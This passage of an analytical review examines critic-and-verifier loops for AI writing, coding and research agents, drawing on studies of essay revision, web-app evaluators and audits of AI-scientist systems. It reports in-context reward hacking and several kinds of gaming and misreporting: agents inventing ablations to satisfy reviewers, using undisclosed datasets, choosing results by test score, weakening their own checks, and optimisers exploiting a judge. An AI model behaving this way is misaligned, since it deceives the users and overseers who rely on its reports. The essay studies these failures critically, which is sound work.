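$$1 - 0.52^4 - 0.48^4 \approx 0.87$$

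A mixed record also doesn't show the order of the verdicts. In the earlier project about the Concierge's memory, the first draft passed and the next three failed, so the FABRICATED verdicts followed an accepted correction.

The objections in the six rejections are detailed enough to make a purely random Corroborator very unlikely, but measuring its error rate would require someone to label a sample of drafts independently. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses a suitable design for another system. Its evaluation set contains 860 decisions with reference labels, 506 from grading criteria for 20 recorded tasks and 354 from variants with planted faults and matching controls. The planted faults reveal false acceptances, and the controls reveal false rejections. For the writing system, people could label existing drafts against their sources without seeing the verdicts, then insert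 an unsupported claim into some of the sound drafts and run the Corroborator again.

### A rising score in a loop that stops on it

The rise in the Critic's score looks like more direct evidence of improvement. The average gain is 24.91 points, and the average percentage gain is 78.85 per cent. The percentage is so large partly because projects with low starting scores can have very large percentage gains, which pull up the average. The refusal went from 28 to 92, a gain of 64 points or 229 per cent, whereas a project that goes from 75 to 85 gains 10 points or 13 per cent.

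Suppose three projects start at 72, a fourth starts at 24, and all four end at 85. The first three each gain 13 points, or 18 per cent, and the fourth gains 61 points, or 254 per cent. The mean rise is 25 points and the mean relative rise is 77 per cent, close to both published figures. But the mean score rises from 60 to 85, which is only 42 per cent. The fourth project's poor first draft accounts for most of the difference between the two percentages. The published 95 per cent confidence interval for the relative rise is correspondingly wide, from 57.04 to 102.73 per cent.

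Waites also reports a mean gain of 14.70 points per round, but multiplying this by the number of rounds overstates the total gain. A project with 4.30 rounds has 3.30 steps between its first and last draft, and at 14.70 points a step it would gain about 49 points, twice the actual mean. The figures can differ because drafts that the Corroborator rejects receive no score, and because short projects with a large jump weigh heavily in an average of rates.

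A more serious problem is that the rising score also determines when the loop ends. A project normally stops once the Critic gives it 85 or more, so a completed project has a high last score almost by definition.

An extreme example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the draft never changes in quality, and in every round the Critic gives it 55, 65, 75 or 85 at random, each with probability one quarter. The loop stops at the first 85. The mean first score is

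$$\frac{55 + 65 + 75 + 85}{4} = 70$$

while the final score is always 85, so the records show a "gain" of 15 points. The chance of stopping in any round is one quarter, so the loop takes four rounds on average. With possible scores of 35, 60, 60 and 85 instead, the gain would be 25 points, still over four rounds on average, which is very close to what the writing system recorded.

This shows what the data cannot exclude, not what happened. Real drafts changed between rounds, sometimes a great deal, and a Critic whose scores for the same text ranged from 35 to 85 would be remarkably erratic. Some of the measured gain is probably real. The difficulty is to say how much, which is clearer if the score in round $t$ is written as $S_t = q_t + e_t$, where $q_t$ is the draft's quality on the Critic's scale and $e_t$ is the error in that particular score. If the loop stops in round $N$, then

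$$\mathbb{E}[S_N - S_1] = \mathbb{E}[q_N - q_1] + \mathbb{E}[e_N - e_1]$$

The first term on the right is the improvement. The second would be zero if the last round were chosen without regard to its score, but stopping at 85 favours rounds that the Critic happened to score too high. In the example with a mean of 70, the first term is zero and the second is 15.

The stopping rule also explains why only three of the 98 projects had a lower final score than first score. Waites attributes those three declines to changes in the specification partway through. A project that stops as soon as it reaches the threshold can hardly end below its first score, even if the draft gets worse, so the rarity of declines is only weak evidence about the quality of the drafts.

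Rescoring the first and last drafts would remove much of this effect, provided that the reviewer did not know which was which and the new scores did not affect when to stop. Scoring the same draft several times would measure how erratic the Critic is. Neither check would show whether a consistent Critic rewards the right things. Testing that requires human ratings, which some studies of other writing loops have collected but Waites does not have.

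### The missing comparisons

Waites acknowledges most of these limits. Every run used Claude 4.5 models, every task was document composition, people supervised the work throughout, and the system drafted its own evaluation. There was no control group. He concludes that the observations justify an investigation but are not "definitive evidence". That conclusion is fair, and considerably more cautious than the paper's claim that the even split of verdicts demonstrates genuine quality control.

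He argues that the size of the dataset partly addresses the problem of self-description, since the same patterns appear across hundreds of projects. But the 474 projects come from the development of the paper itself, and some of them repeat the same work. The section on institutional memory took at least nine projects, each with its own count of rounds. The data therefore contain fewer than 474 independent observations, and if the confidence intervals treat every project as independent, they are too narrow.

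The first proposed experiment would give a single agent all the writing and checking roles. The second would keep the roles separate but only instruct agents not to read restricted documents. Waites predicts that the version with enforced access restrictions will detect fabrication better and improve quality more than either alternative, and accepts that his claims would be weaker if it does not. The third would repeat the tasks with other models, including Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral, and extend the design to other domains. He estimates that the whole programme would take about two person-years, plus computing costs.

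As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the system or an ablation, a test that removes one component to measure its effect. Waites's March follow-up contains no measurements. Work on other systems gives some idea of what these experiments might show.

The evidence is mixed on whether a single agent does as well as several. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) formalises the conditions under which one model, taking on each role's prompt in turn, produces the same distribution of transcripts as separate agents running on that model. Under those conditions, any benefit from using several agents would have to come from differences in what each call to the model contains. In *CUAWright* (2026), which concerns agents that operate computers, a single agent did as well as several, and the newest models checked their own answers without a separate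 verifier. But when *FS-Researcher* (2026) merged the agent that gathers evidence with the one that writes the report, quality fell, apparently because browsing and writing had to share the same context. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compared seven configurations on ten benchmarks and found gains on some tasks and losses on others.

There is more reason to expect Waites's observation about his prototype to hold up for separation by instruction only. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) found that models selected explicitly forbidden tools in 4 to 37 per cent of adversarial cases. Confirming his observation would show that enforcement keeps the Critic away from the sources more reliably, but not that keeping it away improves the result. If the Critic followed its instructions, the enforced and instructed versions would behave alike, and the experiment could not show whether reading the sources does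 any harm. The design needs another condition, in which the Critic may read the sources and everything else stays the same.

Evidence for a related form of separation is mixed. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compared reviewers that saw only a finished piece of work with reviewers that still had the conversation that produced it. Fresh reviewers did better than reviewers that looked twice in the same session, but their advantage over a single same-session review shrank under re-examination. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports F1 scores of 28.6 per cent for fresh review and 27.1 per cent for a single same-session review, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.26$). F1 here combines the share of known errors a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are right. The result does not carry over directly to Waites's Critic, which lacks the sources, whereas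 these reviewers lacked the production history. It is still a reason to measure the benefit of restricting a reviewer's information rather than assume it.

An experiment's outcome measure matters as much as its conditions. If the experiment compared designs by the Corroborator's verdicts and the Critic's scores, a single agent would be grading its own work, and the results could not distinguish a lenient checker from an honest writer. Reproducing the 52 per cent rejection rate with another model would not count as a success, because a better Composer should lower it.

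*The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing each output with a reference answer. It tested an agent on extracting eligibility criteria from 40 clinical trial protocols, with and without written task skills and a verification loop. The base agent had an F1 score of 65.4 per cent. Skills alone raised this to 68.0, verification alone to 73.1, and both together to 79.9. The base agent and reference answers were the same throughout, so the 7.7-point gain from verification alone measures its effect on the finished output.

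Essays have no single reference answer, but people could count the unsupported claims in each finished draft and rate its usefulness without knowing which version of the system wrote it. A small first trial of 200 finished drafts would cost about $92 in model charges, at $0.46 per completed project, and most of the expense would be paying people to read them.

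## Essays and web applications revised for a critic's score

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, collected the human ratings that Waites's records lack. They studied a simpler loop, with no verifier, in which a language model revised college application essays for a score. The generator (their "author") and the critic (their "judge") were the same model under different prompts. They ran the loop with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both old models now.

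### Five revisions of 23 essays

The 23 starting essays dated from 2019 or earlier, so students had almost certainly written them without a language model. In each round the judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave an overall score, and wrote comments. The author then rewrote the essay. Each run lasted five rounds.

Pan and colleagues also varied how much history the agents could see. The author and the judge each saw either one or three previous rounds. Testing all four combinations on 23 essays gave 92 runs per model.

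Twenty-three hired raters, all native English speakers who had studied or taught the humanities, scored the essays on the judge's rubric to check whether the writing was getting better. Three raters scored each essay, and nobody saw two essays from the same run. An "offline" copy of the judge also scored each essay by itself, with no history, and the author never received its scores.

The GPT-3.5 judge and the human raters roughly agreed about the original essays. Over the next rounds the judge's scores climbed and then levelled off, while the human scores stalled and, in the last round, fell. The offline judge used the same model and rubric but took no part in the loop, and its scores stayed close to the human scores throughout. The inflation therefore came from the judge's participation in the loop, not simply from using a language model as a judge.

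Human and judge scores rose together through the last revision only on conventions, the item closest to having right answers. On the other items, human scores stopped improving after the first revision or fell over the last few.

A sample run from the paper suggests what the judge rewarded. The essay is about a student whose choral speaking team mostly fails to turn up for practice. The first revision replaced the shadow in the student's sentence "I felt a shadow enveloping me" with "an overwhelming sense of disappointment". It made many similar changes, and the judge's score for details rose from 5 to 8. The original ended with a joke about the team reaching the top three. The second revision followed the joke with two sentences on trust, motivation and leadership style, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The third revision repeated the second word for word, but the judge took one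 point off depth and two off details.

In the same review, the judge asked for more about the specific strategies the student had used to inspire the team. Only the student could supply those. A model with only the essay can restate it or make something up, and this loop had no corroborator to catch an invented strategy.

### In-context reward hacking

Pan and colleagues call the pattern with GPT-3.5 in-context reward hacking. The last step of Waites's refusal case resembled it, but the evidence there could not establish it. *Reward hacking* usually refers to training, where a model learns to score well on an imperfect measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Pan and colleagues identify the in-context form by comparing the judge's scores with human scores on the same rubric. They distinguish it from a side effect, such as making tweets more toxic while revising them for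 engagement, because in the essay loop the quality the judge was scoring failed to improve.

A high score alone is not a sign of it. Let $J_t$ be the judge's average score after $t$ revisions and $H_t$ the human average on the same scale. The growth in the judge's overrating is

$$\Delta_t = (J_t - H_t) - (J_0 - H_0)$$

If the judge always scores one point too high, $\Delta_t$ stays at zero and the judge still ranks the drafts correctly. For this reason, Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, recommends subtracting the starting gap between the judge's and human scores, and also reporting the two scores separately. With GPT-3.5, $\Delta_t$ grew because the judge's scores rose without a matching rise in the human scores. With GPT-4, the judge also overrated the revisions, but the human scores rose in the later rounds too, so the loop was probably improving the essays,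 though by less than the judge's scores suggested.

Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish a trend. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) provides newer evidence consistent with this. It compared how four judges ranked expert human writing against a model's. On sections of research papers, all four ranked the human writing higher. On stories and Wikipedia-style text, the weakest judge, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked the model's writing higher, while the other three still favored the human versions. A judge that ranks model prose above expert prose will tend to reward an author for making expert prose more like a model's.

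### Why a shared history mattered

When GPT-3.5 served as both author and judge, the gap between the judge's scores and human scores was clear if both agents saw the same number of past rounds, and it was larger when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. The gap was not statistically significant when one agent saw three rounds and the other saw one. The amount of history can't explain this, because the unequal settings included more history than the setting where both agents saw one round.

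Pan and colleagues' explanation is that the author and judge, which are the same model, come to interpret the rubric in similar ways and make the same mistakes. Different instructions keep the roles apart at first, but those instructions become a smaller part of what each agent reads as the dialogue grows. If the model confuses ornate wording with vivid detail, the author will add ornate wording and the judge will reward it.

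The offline judge's scores are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this account. That judge had the same weights as the author and so should have had the same blind spots, but its scores stayed near the human ones. Whatever the agents shared must have depended on the conversation. Perhaps a judge that can see its earlier advice gives credit for following it, but that would not explain why the gap was not significant when the judge saw three rounds of history and the author saw only one. With only 23 essays in each setting, though, a modest gap could have gone undetected.

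*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested whether the training that makes a model's prose more predictable also makes the model prefer predictable prose as a judge. The training changed the models' writing but barely changed their judging, which is evidence against the idea that a model's taste as a reader simply follows its habits as a writer. However, every trained judge failed a basic competence check that the untrained base models passed, and one preferred a story's words in scrambled order 87 per cent of the time. The results therefore provide little evidence about the judges people use now.

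A shared record of scores can help. In *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025), models received a growing list of their previous responses with a numerical score for each. Their responses improved as the list grew, even when the same model supplied the scores. Unlike the essay judge's feedback, this feedback contained no written advice, which may matter if part of the problem is that the judge rewards following its advice.

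### The same problem with newer models

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) is the closest recent parallel to the essay experiment. A writer model finds and analyses a dataset and writes a short paper about it. A program runs the project in a clean environment and reports what failed, and a grader model scores the work on 26 items. The writer revises twice. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, served as both writer and grader in all 49 possible pairings, with three runs per pairing.

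The average score rose from 59 to 76 per cent, mostly in the first revision. About a third of the rise came from fewer projects scoring zero. Models grading their own final submissions gave them about 9 points more than the other graders did. This large bonus isn't necessarily in-context reward hacking, because a grader could have been just as generous to its own first draft.

Alexander also let the writers revise without feedback, with the same time and tools. Excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, they averaged 74 per cent without feedback and 78 per cent with it when the other models did the marking, so the critique itself added about four points. A grader scoring the same submission three times varied by almost that much, although such errors partly cancel out over many runs.

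The program that ran the projects measured quality without relying on a grader's opinion. The share of projects that ran from start to finish rose from 73 to 79 per cent with feedback, and reached 80 per cent without it. But Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 17 working projects out of 21 in the first round to 12 in the last, although every writer's average score rose by at least 3 points. Its revisions must have broken some projects that had worked. The score covers much more than whether the code runs, so other parts of the projects may have improved, but a user who needed a working project would more often have got one from the first draft than from the last.

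After two rounds of feedback, 44 per cent of the final submissions still falsely identified the writer as a model from a different developer. Nearly all of these were written by Google, DeepSeek and Z.AI models but named an Anthropic model as the writer. A grader that reads only the project files probably cannot tell which model wrote them.

Programming offers a more direct test, because researchers can make the feedback wrong on purpose. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted incorrect test cases into coding tasks. In their example, a model's first program passes every correct test and fails two incorrect ones. The model receives the result of one incorrect test and changes the program to pass it. The revised program then fails most of the hidden tests that measure real correctness. The model couldn't edit the tests, so it should have kept the original program. Both open-weight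 and proprietary models sometimes abandoned correct programs after misleading feedback. Training on examples with such feedback reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

A judge can also make errors because it favours certain wording. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a loop that rewrote the instructions of an agent reviewing legal documents. A judge decided whether the agent's explanation of each problem matched a human reviewer's. The loop exploited this judge's preference for certain standard terms by changing the instructions so that every explanation began with them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, while the agent's precision in finding problems didn't change. Wahi could tell that the improvement was empty because the system scored problem-finding separately from the explanations.

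These are reports from one developer's systems, with between 9 and 100 cases in each test set, so the size of the jump may not be typical. Inflation in the essay loop affects only one essay, while instructions that exploit a judge stay in use and affect every later document. But Wahi points out in the paper on optimising scores that people can read saved instructions, compare versions and go back to an earlier one.

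### Anthropic's evaluator for web applications

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, March 2026), by an engineer at Anthropic, describes a loop whose critic could use the thing it was judging. The article covers several *harnesses*, meaning the software around a model that runs its tools and passes work between agents. The results are Anthropic's observations of its own models in a few showcased runs, with no independent raters.

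The first harness designed web pages. The evaluator scored each page for design quality, originality, craft (such as spacing and contrast) and functionality, with extra weight on the first two because Claude already did well on the others. The evaluator was calibrated with scored examples, and it used Playwright, a browser-control tool, to move around the live page and take screenshots. A run went through 5 to 15 rounds and could last four hours. After each review, the generator decided whether to refine its design or start again with a different one.

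Scores rose and then levelled off, and the designs became more elaborate. In a run for a fictional Dutch art museum, the ninth version was a polished dark page of the kind Rajasekaran expected. For the tenth, the generator discarded it and built a three-dimensional gallery with paintings on the walls and doorways between the rooms. Small, safe revisions would be unlikely to produce such a design.

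But Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. One person's preference is much weaker evidence than ratings from three people per essay, but the pattern resembles the results of the essay experiment. It is a reason to keep every version instead of automatically releasing the last one.

The generator also had the criteria in its prompt, and even before any feedback, its first attempts were noticeably better than those of a model without them. (Huang and colleagues had made a similar point about Self-Refine, where stating a requirement at the start worked better than introducing it through feedback.) But a phrase in the criteria about "museum quality" had the side effect of making the designs look more alike.

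The second harness built whole applications. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification, and the generator built the features in stages. Before each stage, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until they agreed. After each stage, the evaluator clicked through the running application, checked its database, and graded the result on several criteria. The stage failed if any criterion scored below its minimum.

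One stage of work on a program for making retro video games had 27 test criteria for the level editor alone. The evaluator's reports were specific enough to act on. For example, it found that a tool for filling a rectangle placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), a talk about the same work, describes another bug the evaluator found that had passed the program's unit tests, which check pieces of code separately.

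### A lenient critic and how to tune it

The evaluator was more lenient at first. In early runs, Rajasekaran saw it find real problems, rationalise them as minor and approve the work. It also tested the obvious features but missed bugs in less common situations. Making the evaluator a separate agent did not remove its leniency towards a model's work, but Anthropic's post reports that tuning a separate evaluator to be sceptical was far easier than making a generator critical of its own output.

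Rajasekaran corrected the prompt over several rounds using the evaluator's logs, but the final evaluator still missed small layout faults and bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

A judge can be lenient because it doesn't look closely or because it misjudges what it finds. In Wahi's work on rating code, a judge gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge had noticed the error handling but praised it as defensive, so telling such a judge to look more carefully wouldn't help.

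Wahi tried to correct the judge by revising its instructions over six rounds and comparing its scores with reference scores for 54 code repositories. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
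| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Only the last change, asking for the reasons before the score, clearly helped. A language model writes from left to right, so a judge that gives the score first then writes reasons to fit it, while reasons written first can influence the score. The gain is plausible but small, at three more matches than the original rubric. Human engineers had scored only 15 of the repositories, and a model calibrated to their scores had scored the other 39, so much of the table measures agreement with another model.

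Automatic tuning has a further risk because it is also a loop that follows a score. In an early version of Wahi's system, the optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge then stopped answering in the required format, and the scoring program filled in a 3 wherever it couldn't find a rating. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder as the best rubric until a person noticed. Someone who reads the logs, as Rajasekaran did, would be unlikely to miss this kind of failure, although the resulting evaluator is tuned to one person's taste.

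### What the extra time and money bought

*Harness design for long-running application development* reports results for the game maker from a single agent and from the full harness, both using Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games didn't respond to the keyboard. In the harness's version, the game ran and the player could move the character, though the character sank into a platform and a wall blocked part of a level.

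It is hard to say how much the evaluator contributed to this, because the harness also had a planner, which had turned one sentence into 16 features, and spent 22 times as much money. The budget matters because four of Alexander's seven writers, when given their whole allowance of time and tool calls in a single session, came within three points of the final scores they reached with feedback. A single agent with $200 to spend would have been a fairer comparison. Prabaker and Wilson present the harness as an expensive experiment rather than a sensible default.

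In a later run, a simplified harness using Claude Opus 4.6 built a music production program in 3 hours and 50 minutes for $124.70, with three rounds of building and checking. The evaluator's three checks cost $10.39 in total. The two rebuilds that followed the first and second checks cost $42.77, so acting on the criticism cost about four times as much as producing it. The interface looked finished, but the checks found that basic functions didn't work. The first check found that users couldn't drag audio clips along the timeline, and the second found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

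### What each evaluator could observe

The essay judge had only the text, a rubric and sometimes its own earlier judgments. If it mistook a longer, more abstract sentence for a vivid one, nothing in the next round would reveal the error. Anthropic's evaluator could test the application by pressing a key and seeing whether the character moved, and the result did not depend on how confident the generator was or how good the page looked. Waites's Critic is closer to the essay judge because it cannot open the sources.

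With a browser, the critic could check whether a button worked but not whether a design was original, and in the design loop Rajasekaran sometimes preferred an earlier version. The two cases also used models more than two years apart, and only the essay experiment had independent raters. They support the idea that observing behaviour keeps a critic's score closer to real quality, but they don't separate that effect from the other differences between the cases.

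Running the program helps only if the test is a good one. *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap* (2026) studied a loop in which a model writes checks for software, runs them, and repairs the checks that fail. When a check was hard to get right, the model often weakened it, for example by testing that a result existed instead of whether it was correct. The checks then passed but detected less. Anthropic's generator also proposed its own tests, but it had to agree on them with the evaluator before writing any code, which at least made it harder to lower the standard afterwards.

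The evaluator could confirm that the music program's controls worked by setting the tempo, adding a melody and building a drum track, but it could not judge how the music sounded because Claude cannot hear. When people at Anthropic listened to the result, they found the application well developed but the music poor.

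## Research papers written by agents under review

Several systems now use language-model agents to run experiments and write papers about them. In some of these systems, an automated reviewer criticises each draft without access to the code or the results, and the writing agent revises the paper to address the criticisms. A draft can then describe an experiment that nobody ran, and the reviewer, like anyone who reads only the paper, has no way to tell.

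### From an idea to a reviewed paper

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system in detail, including what went wrong during development. A person supplies a published paper with its source text and code. A language model lists the paper's limitations and proposes a way to improve on it. A coding agent then writes the program, and separate software runs it. The agent modifies the program until its results beat the original paper's, for up to 50 trials. Finally, it writes ablations to test the parts and settings of its method.

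A writing agent drafts the paper from summaries of the results and revises it in three rounds. In each round it receives feedback on logical consistency, formatting and figures, then comments from AI reviewers, which are GPT-4o models following a conference's review form. For the consistency feedback, the writing agent checks its own draft against the code and the result summaries. This check comes before the AI reviewers' comments, and after the last review the system only adjusts the paper's length. If the agent invented an experiment in reply to that review, no later step would compare it with the results. Waites's engine, by contrast, sends every draft revised for its Critic back through the Corroborator.

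### A reviewer's request for more experiments

During development, Miyai and colleagues found that the reviews could cause fabrication. The AI reviewer received a draft after the experiments had ended and objected that "validation through thorough ablation studies is insufficient". The workflow had no step for running more ablations, so the writing agent could defend the existing ones, admit that it had no others, or make some up. It often made up ablation studies in the next draft, and the review score rose.

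The reviewer's request was reasonable, and a human referee might well have made it. But the reviewer saw only the manuscript, so describing an ablation that was never run met the request as well as running one would have. Miyai and colleagues don't report how often this happened or how much the scores rose.

They tried two remedies. They told the writing agent not to invent data when a comment asked for an experiment it did not have, and they gave it the real results in a structured summary with a detailed description of each setting. The summary was particularly important because the agent still tended to fabricate data, even when told not to, unless it had enough correct information to write from.

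Neither remedy ended the problem. Miyai and colleagues compared three finished papers with the code and results, and found that at least two described auxiliary experiments that the system had never run. The made-up experiments appeared in passages about ablations and analysis, where readers are less likely to notice them than in the main results.

The instructions may have made it unnecessarily hard for the agent to be honest. If a reviewer asked for something impossible, the revision prompt instructed the agent to first try presenting the gap as a strength or a deliberate choice, and to say that the experiment fell outside the study only as a last resort. The general writing guide also instructed it to leave out any limitations section. Miyai and colleagues do not report a comparison with a more candid prompt, so it is unclear how much these instructions contributed.

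A high review score did not mean that a generated paper was free of invented results. Miyai and colleagues generated 18 papers, six from each of three published papers, and released one from each set. In one set, they chose a paper that DeepReviewer, a separate reviewing model, had scored at 6 over others scored at 6.25 and 6.50, which contained more invented numbers and claims.

Comparing the text with the results would not have caught every error either. In one project, the task was to tell images of familiar kinds from images of unfamiliar kinds. The usual test program feeds in the two groups in separate batches. The coding agent often wrote code that adjusted the scores using statistics from each batch, and since each batch held images from only one group, the adjustment depended on the right answer. The false gain appears in both the logs and the paper, so to catch it someone has to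 read the code and know how researchers in the field run the test.

### The audit of Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), from Nihar Shah's group at Carnegie Mellon University, tests two other open-source systems for flaws of this kind. Agent Laboratory carries out a researcher's idea, while AI Scientist v2 also proposes the idea. The group invented a task so that it could not have appeared in either system's training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

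In one experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the labels in the test set. With 30 per cent reversed, a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score 70 per cent, so a much higher score would mean something was wrong. AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 100 per cent in three of its 20 runs and 97.48 per cent in another.

Luo and colleagues found five runs in which AI Scientist v2 used a subset of the data or created its own data set, though it had not looked at the test answers. Agent Laboratory also changed the data in two of its 20 runs, using a subset once and synthetic data once. According to its logs, it used the synthetic data to speed up training or prototyping. Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the change, and AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes omitted it too.

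Another experiment tested for selective reporting. Both systems produce several candidate experiments, and an internal scoring step chooses which to develop or report. Machine-learning researchers normally make this choice using validation data and keep the test data for one final measurement. Luo and colleagues gave the scoring step five candidates whose ranking was the same on training, validation and test results. They then reversed the test results, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result.

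In 200 trials before the reversal, AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate with the weakest training and validation results. Afterwards it chose that candidate 49 per cent of the time. Agent Laboratory chose the weakest candidate 1 per cent of the time before the reversal and 10 per cent after, while its choice of the strongest fell from 78.5 to 43.5 per cent. Choosing by test score inflates the reported result even if every number is real. If five equally good methods have test scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the five scores will on average be about 2.3 points above the methods' true level.

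Whether this counts as misconduct by the agents is debatable, since the developers built the scoring step to receive the test results. Luo and colleagues also found no deliberate choice of flattering metrics. Many of the other faults look like carelessness. Agent Laboratory had to choose from a list of 20 data sets, and took the first four in 82 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice. AI Scientist v2 replaced both metrics in its instructions with others in 16 of 40 runs.

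The audit drew wider attention in May 2026, after Shah spoke about it at a research-integrity conference in Vancouver. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report in *Science*, he said that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. His reported claim goes further than the paper, which documents undisclosed data sets and attributes them to a preference for quick ways to good scores.

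The developers did not dispute the findings. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that the core findings were worth taking seriously and that such systems already carry disclaimers about needing human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, who worked on AI Scientist, said its developers do not advocate publishing the output as it is. Both replies leave the checking to the user, but Shah said his team had needed "a lot of sleuthing" to find the problems, and a user who reads only the finished paper would probably miss them.

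Luo and colleagues measured how much the logs and code help. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, and asked a language model to find it. The model was right 51 per cent of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 per cent when also given the logs and code. For data leakage, where test data gets into training, accuracy rose from 45.5 to 80 per cent.

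Part of this difference comes from the design. Leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the natural output, so the team added them by hand. For leakage, they describe editing the code and the logs to match but don't mention changing the paper. If they left it unchanged, someone reading only the paper could not have found the leakage.

Even with all the files, the auditor flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects. If 10 projects in 100 had a fault, it would flag about 8 of them and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. Its flags could help a person decide where to look, but requiring projects to pass the audit would block many sound ones.

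### 135 papers on open problems

The systems in that audit ran on models from 2025 or earlier. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer agents, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Each agent attempted all 15, which gave 135 submissions.

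The team and the scientists wrote an integrity rubric for each problem. It lists conditions that would make a submission untrustworthy whatever its results, such as a number in the paper that can't be traced to a log. The agents knew these conditions before they started. GPT-6 Astra judged every submission four times, with access to the paper, the code and the logs. A condition counted as met if GPT-6 Astra found it met in at least three of the four judgements.

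Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed at least one integrity condition. Many had several defects, so the counts overlap.

| Defect | Submissions |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
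| The paper misreports baseline results | 15 |
| The agent hard-coded results and presented them as computed | 2 |

The three most common defects are disagreements between the paper and another file. Someone with only the PDF would be unlikely to find them, because a paper can be internally consistent and still describe a method that is not in the code.

Only three agents had submissions that passed: GPT-6 Astra with 11 of its 15, GPT-5.6 Sol with 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 4. A single missed condition was enough to fail a paper, but a looser threshold of 90 per cent would not have passed any from the other six agents. A paper could also pass without being good. Only one of the 135 submissions was complete, and none met the scientist's standard for a successful follow-up.

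The agents could have found many of these defects themselves. Whenever an agent finished, Lee and colleagues restarted it, up to five times, and asked it to review its own workspace, which held all its code and logs. They later read the records of 64 runs and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one of those 58, the agent running Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the same program. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent relied on it in later reviews. The agent didn't notice the omission in the logs because it compared them with the faulty list instead of the original plan.

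In 34 of the 64 runs, Lee and colleagues also found what they call insufficient backtracking, where an agent recognises that it has missed a requirement but documents the shortfall or settles for a weaker solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, acknowledged that its method had missed the sample-efficiency target and had done worse on all three transfer materials, then wrote the paper around those results. Stopping short of the goal counts against the agent as a researcher, but admitting the shortfall is much better than claiming success. A loop that penalises every such admission could push the writer towards hiding shortfalls. The separate integrity rubric helps because an unsuccessful paper can still pass it.

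### Real numbers attached to the wrong experiment

A failed integrity check does not show whether the agent made a number up or took it from the wrong place. To investigate this, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of these submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The others did not appear in any available result, although an agent might have computed some without saving them.

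Alfaqeeh and colleagues reserve the word "fabrication" for numbers that the agent never produced. In the broader sense used so far, it also covers misattributed numbers. The distinction still matters for the verifier, because the obvious automatic check, searching the logs for the number, accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of the misattributed ones.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on the matching value in a result file. The score is

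$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

where $C$ is the set of words around the number and $E$ is the set of words in the value's label and file path. If $C$ has nine words, $E$ has four and they share three, there are ten distinct words in all and the score is $3/(\sqrt{10}\times 3) \approx 0.32$. The strict version of the program requires at least 0.12. It also repeats the search with up to ten false values close to the real one, and certifies the number only if the real value scores higher than all of them.

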